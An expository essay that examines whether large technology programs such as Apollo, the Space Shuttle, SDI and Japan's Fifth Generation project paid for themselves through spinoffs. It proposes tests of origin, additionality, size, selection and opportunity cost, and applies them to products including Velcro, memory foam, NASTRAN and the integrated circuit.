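# Spinoff claims from grand technology programs: what the historical record shows

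## What is a spinoff claim, and which programs made them?

A spinoff claim is an argument that a large technology program repaid some of its cost through useful things it produced outside its own mission. The most familiar examples concern NASA, which many people credit with inventing Velcro. According to NASA's *Spinoff Frequently Asked Questions*, Velcro is a Swiss invention from the 1940s. NASA was not founded until 1958, and the Apollo astronauts used Velcro to anchor their equipment in zero gravity.

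Someone who defends the Moon landings by pointing to Velcro is claiming that Velcro is useful, that the space program led to its invention, and that it therefore helps justify the program's cost. Velcro is useful, but the space program did not lead to its invention, so it does not help justify the cost.

Causation is often much harder to settle. Dan Lockney, who runs NASA's technology transfer program, gives an example in *There's More Space in Your Life Than You Think* (2026), an episode of the agency's podcast. In his account, Ed Saltzman, a NASA aerodynamicist, cycled to work in the 1970s through the turbulence behind flat-fronted trucks. He thought of giving a truck a rounded nose like the Space Shuttle's, and tests on a modified box truck showed that the shape saved fuel. Saltzman and colleagues from the Department of Transportation took the design to the truck manufacturers, who turned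 it down. Lockney says that every new truck had it the next year, and that each manufacturer said its own research had produced it. The manufacturers may have copied NASA, or the energy crisis may have led them to the same design anyway. The worth of the spinoff claim depends on which happened, and we can't tell from an anecdote from one side.

Even NASA's own people disagree about whether the spinoffs it produced justify its spending. Jim Bridenstine, then the agency's administrator, told a congressional hearing in 2018 that its budget "always returns far more than the investment", according to The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About*. Lockney is more careful. On the podcast he declined to call NASA's licensing income a return on investment, because NASA is investing in research and exploration, and he admitted to the magazine that building a spaceship was an inefficient way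 to develop a heart device. The astronomer Carl Sagan made much the same objection in 1985, arguing that people who want a household appliance can develop it directly for far less than the price of a trip to the Moon. His objection is about opportunity cost, or what the same money and people would have produced in their best other use.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

From here on, *spinoff* means a product, process, tool or firm that derives from a program's work but falls outside its mission. NASA uses the word more loosely. Its *Spinoff Criteria* admit any commercial product that incorporates NASA technology or "technical assistance", and *NASA's History of Spinoff Tech*, a summary for teachers from Texas State EPDC, includes products that used NASA technology at any stage of manufacture. By that standard, the Speedo swimsuit of the 2008 Olympics is a NASA spinoff, because NASA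 tested fabrics for it in a wind tunnel after Speedo approached the agency. The label doesn't show how much of the swimsuit's success was due to NASA.

The words "outside a program's mission" also exclude many benefits. The American Scholar rightly lists weather satellites among the things for which NASA can claim credit, but NASA launched them to watch the weather, so better forecasts were their purpose. One volume of NASA's own Spinoff series made this distinction, separating satellite weather monitoring from spinoff, which it defined as the secondary use of technology. Without the distinction, an advocate can count the same forecasts twice, as the reason for the satellite and as an extra benefit.

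A *byproduct* is any useful result other than the stated goal. The term includes spinoffs as well as trained people, shared facilities and scientific findings.

A *spillover* is a benefit to people or firms who neither paid for the research nor carried it out. If truck makers did get the rounded nose from NASA, the fuel that haulage companies saved was a spillover. When a contractor profits from something it developed with NASA, the product is a spinoff, but the contractor's profit isn't a spillover.

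Lastly, the *demand effect* is the output and employment that the spending itself creates, regardless of what anyone learns from it. Olin Teague, a Texas congressman, described a demand effect in 1963 when he said that space spending had set the blood coursing through the arteries of the economy. The American Scholar calls this "space Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued that governments can lift a slack economy by spending. A demand effect may be real, but it doesn't justify choosing rockets, since a highway program of the same size would have had one too.

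### How a program can benefit outsiders

Products get most of the attention paid to spinoffs. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the image sensor that went into phone cameras, and memory foam came out of a NASA contract for better airline seats. NASA has written that spinoff seldom "just happens" and that most transfers need a catalyst, someone to connect a technology with a possible user. A full accounting of spinoffs would include the cost of making those connections.

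People carry knowledge out of a program when they leave it. By The American Scholar's count, some 400,000 people worked on putting a man on the Moon, and many went to other sectors when Apollo ended in 1972. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned for this route in *Strategic Computing* (1983), its proposal for a machine intelligence program. The agency wanted to build up a base of engineers in industry who understood techniques that only the leading university laboratories then had. This benefit is hard to trace because no patent number links an engineer's later career to the program. It is also hard to credit fully to the program, since able engineers would have learned something useful elsewhere.

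The facilities a project pays for can outlast it, or serve outsiders while it runs, as the wind tunnel served Speedo. DARPA budgeted $79 million for infrastructure in the first three years of Strategic Computing, more than a quarter of the planned $295 million. The money was meant to give researchers across the country computers, network services and quick access to chip fabrication.

A program can help a new technology by buying it early. When a component is still expensive and unproven, a customer who needs it enough to buy it anyway gives the manufacturer income and practice. The Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer was one of the first to use integrated circuits, the chips on which later computers depend. NASA can claim at most a share of the credit, and The American Scholar notes that the military usually gets more of it.

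Scientific findings are a byproduct only when science was not the goal. Apollo's goal was a landing, so its lunar science counts as a byproduct. Ruzic (1976), in *Technology Utilization Program Report*, the first issue of NASA's Spinoff series, claimed that people had learned more about the Moon and the origin of the Earth from six crewed landings than in all earlier history. Nobody could measure that, but the landings did add to knowledge.

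The oddest way a program can lead to spinoffs is by provoking a rival program. Apollo was a response to the Soviet space program. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts that in April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982, alarmed American computer scientists and officials in a similar way, and helped DARPA make its case for Strategic Computing a year later. An advocate who credits the first program with the benefits of the second should also include the second program's cost in the accounting.

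### The five programs

NASA's human spaceflight programs, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and fusion research were all, to varying degrees, moonshots, meaning programs that commit large resources to one ambitious goal with a substantial chance of failure. Anyone who proposes a moonshot in AI safety can also defend it by its likely byproducts, and a funder can look at these older programs to see how such defenses turned out. NASA has two rows in the table because Apollo and the Shuttle ended so differently.

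| Program | Dates | Cost in the money of the time | Stated goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA: Apollo | 1960–1973 | $25.8 billion | Land astronauts on the Moon by the end of the 1960s | Goal met in July 1969; six landings in all |
| NASA: Space Shuttle | 1972–2011 | $113.7 billion | Cheap, routine flights to orbit, about 50 a year | Flew for 30 years; missed its cost and flight-rate goals |
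| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | Over $30 billion | Make nuclear ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete" | Never deployed; renamed and redirected |
| Fifth Generation Computer Systems | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) | Parallel computers that reason by logical inference | Working prototypes; no new class of commercial computer |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $600 million planned for the first five years | Machine intelligence, shown in three military applications | Advances in components; not the broad machine intelligence planned |
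| Fusion research | 1950s to the present | No single total; many national budgets | Electricity from the fusion of light atomic nuclei | No commercial power yet; research continues |

These costs are not directly comparable. The Planetary Society compiled the Apollo figure from NASA's budget documents and estimates it at roughly $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Shuttle figure, from NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts*, adds up decades of spending without adjusting for inflation. The total for SDI, the missile defense effort that President Reagan announced in March 1983, comes from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, and runs through fiscal 1993. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the sum for the Japanese project, which employed around 100 young engineers. DARPA's $600 million is an estimate from before the work began, not a record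 of what the agency spent.

Apollo met its goal, so its byproducts came on top of a success. The Shuttle did not meet its cost and flight-rate goals. NASA had told the White House that each flight would cost $7.7 million. By the end of 1985 the cost was over $140 million, seven times the promised figure after inflation, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). The fleet never flew more than nine times in a year, and SpaceNews, using a NASA estimate in 2010 dollars, later put the average cost per flight at nearly $1.6 billion. Fusion research continues, so any verdict on it is provisional. Byproducts matter more to the case for a program that missed its goal. Apollo's defenders can treat a heart pump as a bonus, but defenders of a missile shield that nobody deployed have to rely mostly on its byproducts and any partial progress toward the goal.

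### Why the claims appear when money is short

NASA received about four percent of federal spending in the mid-1960s and has received less than one percent for almost all the time since Apollo. Once it had reached the Moon, the agency lost its best argument for its budget, and members of the House science committee pressed it to publicize the practical uses of its work. The annual Spinoff magazine grew out of a report for congressional budget hearings. The first purpose NASA lists in its own history of the magazine is to be "a convincing justification for the continued expenditure of NASA funds".

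SDI followed a similar course. In May 1993 the Secretary of Defense declared the "Star Wars era" over, renamed the SDI office and put defense against shorter-range missiles ahead of a national shield. That September two former directors of the program, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, published "What Did We Get For Our $30-Billion Investment In SDI/BMD?" The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), which reprints the article, concedes that SDI was never deployed but credits it with preparing the way for today's missile defenses and space capabilities. Missile defense was SDI's mission, so the missile defenses are partial progress toward its goal and only the space capabilities could count as spinoffs.

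Supporters don't need spinoff claims while most people believe in a program's goal. Once the goal has been reached, or looks out of reach, they need reasons for the program that don't depend on it. A spinoff such as a heart pump is one such reason, because it is useful whether or not anybody wants another Moon landing.

Programs under this kind of pressure make other economic arguments as well. When President Nixon's budget office doubted the value of human spaceflight, NASA argued that the Shuttle would save money on launches. It projected 50 flights a year by assuming that the Shuttle would carry nearly every American payload, including military ones. The Columbia board found that many people in the White House budget office knew the studies behind this argument were too optimistic. Nixon approved the Shuttle anyway, for different reasons. He wanted aerospace jobs in key states in an election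 year, which is a demand effect, and his NASA administrator had told him that America could not be absent from space while others were there.

An agency seeking money chooses which products to list and how to describe its part in them, so its account will probably be flattering. Individual claims can still be true. Memory foam, for example, did come out of a NASA contract. The American Scholar also notes a risk for NASA, which is that once the agency justifies itself by its financial return, critics will only ask for a higher one.

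### Forecasts and accounts

Some spinoff claims are forecasts, which advocates make to get a program started or keep it going. Others describe what a program has already produced. Teague made a forecast in 1963 when he said that NASA would bring about "a new industrial revolution". DARPA made one in 1983 when it advised readers not to underestimate the effect of "nonmilitary spin-offs" on the economy. Cooper and Abrahamson made claims of the second kind.

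A forecast can be checked if it comes with a number and a date. The Shuttle's promised price and flight rate concerned its mission rather than its byproducts, but they were precise enough that the Columbia board could compare them with the record and see that the Shuttle had missed them. DARPA's sentence has neither a number nor a date, so almost any later product with some link to the program would seem to support it, and no result could refute it.

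Accounts usually describe a product that exists, but they are a selective sample. NASA's Spinoff had published nearly 2,000 stories by 2019. The American Scholar points out that its writers look for entrepreneurial success, and that Spinoff has never added up the revenue, jobs or lives saved across its stories. Lockney doubts that anyone could, since NASA typically contributes a component or an improvement and a company does the rest.

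People also mix the two kinds of claim, accounts of past returns and forecasts of future ones. In the foreword to Ruzic's 1976 report, NASA official Edward Gray wrote that transfers of space technology "have more than paid for the cost of space exploration", but the figures Ruzic offers in support are largely forecasts. One study of four NASA programs estimated that their secondary benefits "will return" $7 billion over 14 to 20 years, and another estimated that each new dollar of space research would return $23 over the following decade. NASA spent $49.4 billion between 1960 and 1973 alone, according to The Planetary Society. The $7 billion doesn't refute Gray, because it covers only four of NASA's programs, but neither estimate shows that the money had already come back. The same report forecast that the Shuttle would be operational in 1980 and would cut the cost of reaching orbit from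 $600 a pound to $160.

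## How can a spinoff claim be tested?

Edward Gray's claim that space technology had "more than paid for" space exploration holds only if it passes five tests, each of which an investigator can carry out. The products must have come from the space program (origin), and without it they must have arrived later or not at all (additionality). Their value must exceed the cost of developing them (size). The examples must be typical (selection), and the money must not have had a better use (opportunity cost).

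### Origin

The origin test is a check on what the program did. The program may have invented the technology, paid someone else to invent it, improved something that already existed, or only bought it. Velcro fails because NASA was only a customer. To pass, a claim needs dated evidence, such as a contract, patent or published paper, that the program's work came before the product.

A common mistake is to infer a technology's origin from the fact that it has both military and commercial uses. *Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992), a book on military and commercial technology, defines "dual-use technology" as technology with both kinds of application. The definition does not specify where the technology came from, and it is broad. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a review for DARPA, quotes a government commission's view that most important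 technologies are dual-use if described generally enough. The commission's example was imaging sensors, which are used in surveillance systems, video cameras and robots.

The government also uses commercial technology to make military equipment better or cheaper, which White and colleagues call "spin-on." If the same chip is in a missile and a washing machine, the missile program may have paid to develop it, or may have bought it when it was already on the market.

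### Additionality

A spinoff claim can pass the origin test even if the program added little benefit. Suppose NASA invented a device in March and a private laboratory would have invented it in June. NASA did invent the device, but the public got it only three months sooner. Additionality is the part of a benefit that would not have occurred, or would have occurred later, without the program.

Private firms often innovate without a government program. In 2001 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, evaluated the Department of Energy's research since 1978. According to its *Framework for the Study*, the committee and outside experts listed the 22 most important innovations in fossil energy and energy efficiency over that period. They judged that the department had made an influential or dominant contribution to nine. The committee admitted that these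 judgments were subjective, but they show that a government program's presence in a field is weak evidence that the field needed it.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a program, so evaluators have to estimate it. Mathematica's *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976), which NASA commissioned, asked technical experts outside the agency how much NASA had sped up four technologies. The experts disagreed somewhat, so Mathematica calculated the benefits for a minimum, a maximum and a "probable" speed-up.

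The National Academies committee used a fixed rule instead. It assumed that every technology would have reached the market five years later without the department. The rule stops evaluators from choosing a flattering delay for each case, but the five years is still an assumption. The committee chose it as a conservative standard and warned that the true effect could be longer or could take another form, such as wider adoption. For some claims, five years would give the program too much credit. If the energy crisis was already pushing truck makers toward rounded noses, Ed Saltzman's work at NASA may have sped up the change by a year or not at all.

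Both methods depend on what others would have done without the program. Mathematica assumed that if NASA had not done its research, nobody else would have changed theirs. This assumption favors NASA, because a company or another agency that needed the technology might have spent more on it if NASA had not developed it. A later National Academies report includes among the "thorny issues" of evaluation the question of whether a private body would have done equivalent work if the government had not.

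### What an earlier arrival is worth

When a program only makes a technology arrive sooner, its value is an *acceleration benefit*, the worth of having the technology in those extra years. Calculating it requires the yearly benefit B, the number of years gained t, and a discount rate r, the rate at which money counts for less with each year it is delayed.

A benefit of B a year for ever, starting now, is worth B / r. Without the program the same benefits would start t years later, and would be worth (B / r) × (1 + r)^−t. The program gets credit for the difference between these two amounts:

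(B / r) × (1 − (1 + r)^−t)

Suppose a hypothetical technology yields $100 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5%, its gross value is $2 billion. If the program brought the technology forward by two years, it added only two yearly payments of $100 million, which are worth about $95 million and $91 million today. The acceleration benefit is therefore about $186 million. An advocate who claimed the whole $2 billion would overstate the program's contribution more than tenfold.

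| Delay without the program | Acceleration benefit | Share of gross value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $186 million | 9% |
| 5 years | $433 million | 22% |
| 20 years | $1,246 million | 62% |
| The technology never arrives | $2,000 million | 100% |

The benefit therefore depends heavily on the length of the delay, and much less on the discount rate when the delay is short. At a 10% discount rate, the gross value falls by half, to $1 billion, but the benefit of a two-year acceleration falls only to $174 million.

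These figures are values at the date the technology arrives. If the program spent its money ten years earlier, the amount to compare with its cost is about $114 million, which is the $186 million discounted to the date of spending, again at 5%.

It often isn't clear whether the program made any difference. If it is equally likely to have brought the technology forward by two years or to have changed nothing, the expected benefit is half of $186 million, or about $93 million.

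Other people's work on the technology is not a reason to reduce the figure again. Suppose the program did a quarter of the work and a private company did the rest. Because of the company, the technology would have arrived anyway, two years later, and the formula already subtracts everything the company would have achieved alone. Taking a quarter of the $186 million, about $46 million, would subtract the company's contribution a second time. The adjustment for the even chance is different because it reflects doubt about whether the program sped anything up.

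Mathematica's researchers accepted that everyone who contributes to an advance deserves some of the credit. They credited NASA only with speeding up the advance, and measured its share as the difference between the streams of benefits with and without that speed-up. The National Academies committee found no reliable way to quantify the Department of Energy's share in most of the cases it studied. It asked instead which outcomes would not have happened without the department's actions.

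Estimates of this kind need not add up to the total. If two programs were both indispensable to the invented technology, removing either one would lose the whole $2 billion, so each can truthfully claim all of it. That figure is useful to a funder deciding about one of the programs, but adding the two claims would count the same $2 billion twice.

### Size

Advocates often measure a spinoff by the sales of the company that makes it. Sales figures are easy to find, and the Chapman Research Group relied on them when it surveyed companies with NASA spinoffs. Sales usually overstate the benefit, because most of a company's revenue pays for labor, materials and equipment that could have made something else, and customers would have spent their money on another product. If a hospital buys a new heart monitor for $10,000 when an almost equally good one costs the same, measuring by sales counts the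 full $10,000 as a benefit, although society has gained only a slightly better monitor.

Sales can also understate a benefit when buyers would have paid far more than the price. Economists therefore look at what people would be willing to pay for the improvement. Mathematica did this by adding the cost savings from better production methods to the extra value consumers place on better products.

One of Mathematica's cases was multilayer insulation, which NASA developed to keep very cold liquefied gases from boiling away aboard spacecraft. Companies later used it in tanks for transporting liquid hydrogen, helium and nitrogen. Mathematica compared these tanks with ones that used perlite, the next best material. It counted the gas that no longer boiled off and the money haulers saved because the tanks were lighter, but not sales of the insulation.

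The National Academies committee also required comparison with the next best alternative, meaning the best technology already available and commercially proven. Comparing a new furnace with the old one in most people's basements would overstate its benefits if a better furnace was already on sale. The committee subtracted all public and private costs, including those of companies that took no part in the research, and excluded demand effects such as new jobs.

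Strict rules can still produce large estimates of benefits. According to International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001), the Department of Energy programs the committee examined cost the government $13 billion and yielded $40 billion in economic benefits. But most of these benefits were intended, so the result doesn't show what spinoffs are worth.

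### Selection

Even a well-documented spinoff is weak evidence about the whole program if someone chose it because it succeeded. It matters who recorded the case and whether they would also have recorded a failure.

NASA's Spinoff magazine is weak evidence for spinoff claims. In one edition, NASA states that its stories rely on information from the people and companies that use the technology, and that publication does not confirm manufacturers' claims about performance. Companies have a reason to mention NASA, because the name helps sell products, and those that tried a NASA technology and gave it up have no success to report.

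Mathematica said openly that it had chosen technologies with available data, a widely acknowledged NASA role, and benefits that looked large. It warned that nobody could infer the total benefits of NASA's research from these four cases. Its conclusion was less careful, since it described the combined benefit of about $7 billion as more than twice NASA's yearly budget. Those benefits built up over many years and rested on many years of research, so they shouldn't be compared with a single year's budget.

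A fairer sample starts with all of the program's work and traces what became of it, including the parts nobody used. Secrecy makes such a sample harder to collect for military research, the subject of *Beyond Spinoff* and similar books. *SDI spinoffs*, an article in a magazine about technical standards, mentions that the government might suppress SDI's spinoffs for national security reasons. A missing record could then mean either that there was no spinoff or that it was kept secret.

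Patents offer a partial way around the problem, because organizations also file them for inventions that never sell. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) uses patents from organizations that serve the defense sector to compare how fast military and civilian technologies spread. It reports no statistically significant difference after controlling for other factors known to affect diffusion, although many scholars had expected one. The finding doesn't support the idea that military research is an especially rich or poor source of civilian technology, but patent data omit inventions that inventors kept secret or never patented.

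### Opportunity cost

Even a spinoff that would not have existed without the program can be a poor reason to fund the program, because a different program might have produced better spinoffs.

Suppose a program's byproducts are worth $186 million, and spending the program's budget on ordinary research would have yielded byproducts worth $150 million. Only the $36 million difference counts in the program's favor. If ordinary research would have yielded byproducts worth $250 million, the difference counts against the program. A full comparison also includes the stated goals of both.

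The National Academies committee left most accidental benefits out of its measure of success. It granted that they might offset some of the public's costs, but called them "a random consequence of investment" and pointed out that spending elsewhere might have produced some too. Its framework did have a separate category for useful knowledge, which could include unexpected spinoffs, but the committee seldom had a dollar value to enter there.

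*Beyond Spinoff* argues that spinoff from the military was never an effective way to enrich commercial technology, and was at best "a weak and expensive substitute" for supporting it directly, according to the publisher's description on the site of the bookseller Menrva Books. This applies Sagan's objection to a whole national policy. The objection is strongest when someone can name the desired technology in advance. Nobody can fund an unforeseen discovery directly, so research that produced one should be compared with other research that might also have led to surprises. Studies of the returns to other research funding come closest to measuring that alternative.

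### Judging a program in advance

Forecast spinoffs cannot be traced because they do not exist yet. *Spinoffs*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, therefore looks at other research and development programs to begin assessing the spinoff potential of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It considers both new products and new processes.

Comparison with older programs is a better starting point than the hopes of a program's advocates, because the older programs have a record. Counting processes as well as products also makes sense, since a cheaper way of making chips may be worth more than any single product, though it is much less visible to the public. The weak point of any such method is the choice of comparisons, because someone who looks only at programs famous for their spinoffs will forecast too many.

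### The case against strict tests

The tests work best for products, but most of a program's benefit may come from elsewhere. Some engineers carry its methods to other employers, for example, and a thousand of them might matter more than every product in Spinoff magazine. A strict evaluator gives the program no credit for them because their moves leave so few records.

NASA has recognized this gap. In a profile of how industry uses aerospace technology, it admitted that its examples could not capture the "essential role of imaginative and dedicated people" in transferring the technology. The introduction to NASA's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2016) says that the agency seldom examines its spinoff claims very closely. It also reports that social scientists had concluded decades earlier that spinoffs may not reflect the most important ways a program has its effects,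 and that a study of medical technology by sociologist William Sims Bainbridge supports this conclusion.

Research on military technology raises the same difficulty. Cowan and Foray (1995), in *Quandaries in the economics of dual technologies and spillovers*, treat defense research as a source of general knowledge that companies throughout the economy can build on. If most of the benefit spreads this way, a list of transferred devices will miss it. The National Academies committee saw a similar danger in its own work, where it was tempting to focus on the benefits that were easiest to count. It thought a more thorough analysis would probably have raised its totals.

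These are good reasons not to assume that benefits missing from the record don't exist, but they don't show that those benefits are large. Other research programs also train people and spread knowledge, and their records are just as poor, so a comparison should allow for their unrecorded benefits too.

Missing records count more heavily against a spinoff claim when a true claim would be expected to leave them. If NASA had invented a famous product, there would probably be a contract, a patent or a dated report, so failing to find one after a proper search counts against the claim. Training a generation of engineers would leave no such document, so testing that claim requires other evidence, such as where the engineers went, what they did there, and what similar engineers did without the program.

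### The four verdicts

The evidence on a claim can support one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Held up | Good records link the benefit to the program, and it would not have come, or not as early, without it |
| Exaggerated | The benefit is real, but smaller, later or more shared than the claim suggests |
| False | The benefit did not come from the program |
| Undecided | The evidence needed to judge the claim is missing |

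A verdict applies to the claim as stated, so two claims about the same product can receive different verdicts. "NASA improved this pump" may be true even if "NASA invented this pump" is false. If an advocate values a spinoff at $2 billion but the program only made it available two years sooner, the claim is exaggerated, even though the product did come from the program.

The claim that NASA invented Velcro is false, while the claim that Saltzman's work gave American trucks their rounded noses is undecided. Further evidence could move an undecided claim to any of the other verdicts, so "undecided" doesn't mean half true.

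Opportunity cost doesn't affect whether a single spinoff claim is true. Even if a spinoff is real, would not have happened without the program, and is as large as its advocates say, the same money might have done more good elsewhere.

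## Which products came from NASA?

NASA did not invent Velcro, the powdered drink Tang or the non-stick material Teflon, the three inventions most often credited to it, and the agency says so itself. According to NASA's answers to common questions, General Foods developed Tang in 1957 and had it in supermarkets by 1959. DuPont had Teflon in 1938, twenty years before NASA existed.

NASA made these products famous. Tang sold poorly until John Glenn took it into orbit in 1962, which helped its maker, General Foods, but didn't improve the drink. The American Scholar suggests that the myths have lasted partly because they are easy to understand, since Tang is the same thing on Earth and in space.

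Contrary to some lesser myths, NASA did not invent the barcode, the quartz clock or the smoke detector, but it did work on a version of each. It made a barcode that could survive harsh conditions on Space Shuttle parts. In the late 1960s it helped a company make a very accurate quartz clock, about forty years after the first one. For Skylab, its space station of the 1970s, it made a smoke detector with adjustable sensitivity, which Honeywell sold to people who wanted to avoid false alarms while cooking. Neither the clock nor the detector is still on the market.

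### Foam, cameras and software

Memory foam came from a NASA contract for better airline seats. NASA dates the contract to the 1970s and The American Scholar dates the foam to 1966, but on either date NASA paid for the foam before anyone sold it as a mattress. Nobody has shown how much later a similar foam would have reached shoppers without NASA, so its value as a spinoff is undecided.

Phone cameras use a CMOS image sensor, a light detector that manufacturers can make with much the same process as ordinary computer chips. The evidence that it came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory is an article in The American Scholar, which cites no patent or contract. That is thinner evidence than there is for memory foam, but nothing here contradicts the claim, so it holds up for now. The article also says that almost every photograph on Instagram "owes its existence to NASA". This is exaggerated, because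 it would be true only if nobody else would have managed to put a decent camera in a phone, and electronics companies had strong commercial reasons to try.

NASTRAN, a computer program that engineers use to calculate how a structure will bend, vibrate or break under load before anyone builds it, is one of the stronger cases. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, devoted an appendix to it in *Technology Diffusion*, describing it in the title as a major contributor to computer-aided engineering. NASTRAN was also one of the four technologies that Mathematica studied. By 1989, Chrysler had used some of NASA's structural software to design cars, and agricultural engineers at the University of Georgia had used some to try to improve the state's poultry houses, according to a NASA report on its commercial programs (NASA, 1989). The claim that NASA gave industry NASTRAN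 holds up, although Mathematica credited NASA only with speeding up the development of such software.

Licenses can provide a firmer record than any of these stories, because each one is dated evidence that somebody outside NASA wanted the invention. NASA's most-licensed technology is emulsified zero-valent iron, a treatment for polluted ground that Jackie Quinn, an engineer at Kennedy Space Center, developed to clean up pollution from early launches. Companies have since used it across the United States and in Australia and France, and the claim that it is a NASA spinoff holds up too.

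### Cordless tools and MRI

In the same 1989 report, NASA said that Black & Decker developed cordless tools from the tools Apollo astronauts used to collect lunar samples. The U.S. Space Foundation had just honored cordless tools as an Apollo spinoff, along with scratch-resistant lenses and fabric stadium roofs. NASA traced the lenses to the coating on astronauts' visors and the roofs to spacesuits.

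The report doesn't date the first cordless tool or the lunar ones, so it doesn't show which came first. If Black & Decker was already selling battery-powered drills when it began working for Apollo, cordless tools did not come from the Moon program, though the lunar work may have improved later models. An award from a space organization doesn't establish the order either, so the claim is undecided on this evidence.

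Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses magnets and radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body, is easier to judge because NASA denies having invented it. NASA does claim digital image processing. In the mid-1960s, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed a way for computers to enhance pictures of the Moon, and medical engineers later used digital image processing to improve images of organs, including MRI and CT scans. Fusion researchers also claim some of the credit for MRI, through its magnets.

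The claim that NASA invented MRI is false, and the claim that it helped to improve MRI is plausible but depends on NASA's own account. Testimony from patients can't establish how much NASA contributed. The novelist Robert Heinlein told a congressional hearing in 1979 that without space spinoffs he would be dead or "a human vegetable", because his doctors had examined his heart with an image enhancer that came out of the Viking missions to Mars. His recovery is evidence that the equipment worked, but not that hospitals would have lacked such equipment if Viking had never flown. The size of NASA's contribution to medical imaging remains undecided.

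### Apollo and the integrated circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other components in a single piece of semiconductor, so nobody has to wire them together one by one. Almost all modern electronics depend on chips, so the integrated circuit may be the most valuable spinoff anyone has claimed for NASA.

NASA did not invent the integrated circuit. Texas Instruments announced Jack Kilby's version in March 1959, and in July Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a design that eliminated Kilby's hand-wired connections. Fairchild introduced its first commercial chip in March 1961, two months before President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019), a history for the Computer History Museum, also shows that the Navy bought integrated circuits before NASA did. The Navy paid $1,000 each for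 64 of Kilby's circuits to test in its Polaris missile's guidance system, but they arrived too late to be of use.

NASA contributed by buying chips in quantity while they were still expensive and unproven. Eldon Hall worked at the MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance computer. Early in 1962 he told a colleague to buy some of Fairchild's chips and "see if they are real". A hundred arrived within days, at $43.50 each, and tests suggested they would make the computer two and a half times as fast. Rival computer makers objected that nobody had shown chips to be reliable. NASA approved their use anyway, but required rigorous testing and inspections of the suppliers' factories. Hall built all the computer's logic from one type of chip so his team could test it in very large numbers.

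The most quoted statistic about these purchases comes in two versions. NASA claims that MIT had ordered and consumed about 60% of the world's available chips by 1963, while Laws writes that the project consumed 60% of American production during that year. The difference may be slight, since few firms abroad were making chips, but neither source explains how the figure was calculated. Either way, it was a large share of a very small industry. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Apollo consumed 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. That covers only the first version of the computer. Laws writes that the second, which flew on all the crewed missions, took another 800,000.

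Besides bringing in money, the orders pushed Fairchild to improve its manufacturing. The company couldn't keep up with demand because too many of its chips came out of the furnace faulty. Ed Porter, a technician still studying for his engineering degree, suggested growing the silicon layers by a method others had recently developed for transistors, and the proportion of working chips rose more than 25-fold. This is the best evidence that Apollo sped the technology up. But a company with a promising product and such a high failure rate would have wanted to fix the problem for any large customer.

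In 1962, the year Hall chose chips for Apollo, Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom circuits for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. By 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips, according to the Computer History Museum. The missile's engineers can't have been following Apollo's example, because Apollo's computer had not yet proved anything when they chose chips. Texas Instruments had also delivered a demonstration computer to the Air Force in 1961, in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 separate components. Military buyers wanted small, light, low-power electronics for the same reasons that NASA did, and were just as willing to pay for them.

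Nobody seems to have carefully estimated how the integrated circuit would have developed with Minuteman but without Apollo. Apollo was the dominant buyer for about three years at most. Without it, the industry would have had less income and less practice in those years. Fairchild would have suffered most, since the known Minuteman contracts went to other companies, and that might have affected the whole industry because many firms were copying Fairchild's design. A delay of one to three years for the whole industry seems a reasonable guess. At a 5% discount rate, having a technology one to three years earlier is worth between 5% and 14% of its gross value, and even 5% would be an enormous sum for the integrated circuit.

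Apollo may deserve more credit. Laws argues that NASA's commitment to chips made them more credible, which helped to sell them to ordinary businesses. He quotes the historian Paul Ceruzzi, who calls the Apollo contract a major factor in the transformation of Silicon Valley, though not the only one. Commercial demand soon far exceeded demand from Apollo. In the mid-1960s the computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million chips for one series of machines, about twenty times as many as the two versions of the Apollo computer used together, and the leading suppliers lost interest in NASA's small and exacting orders. Philco-Ford, which wanted to get back into the semiconductor business, made most of the chips that went to the Moon.

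NASA did not invent the integrated circuit, but Apollo's early purchases helped the industry grow. NASA follows its 60% figure with a list of products that now contain chips, from televisions to washing machines. The list is an exaggeration if it is meant to suggest that people owe these products to Apollo.

### How Spinoff collects its stories

Most people who cite NASA's spinoffs rely, directly or indirectly, on *Spinoff* magazine. Its first issue, in 1976, had 56 items, including a sewage plant that used technology from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Bob Casey, a Texas congressman, had told NASA's leaders to get into problems "such as waste treatment". In 2019 three writers and editors were finding the stories, and the team sometimes turned up connections that the companies had forgotten. In 2016 it found that NASA had helped John Deere develop self-driving tractors in the early 2000s.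 So the magazine misses some real spinoffs, as well as favoring successful ones.

Through 2019, *Spinoff* averaged about 46 stories an issue, while NASA was producing more than 1,500 inventions a year. BryceTech (2013), an analytics firm, gives a similar count of 1,600 new technologies for 2012 and puts the median value of a spinoff at $1 million a year. If that median is right, the typical spinoff has modest value, and a few very large ones account for most of any total.

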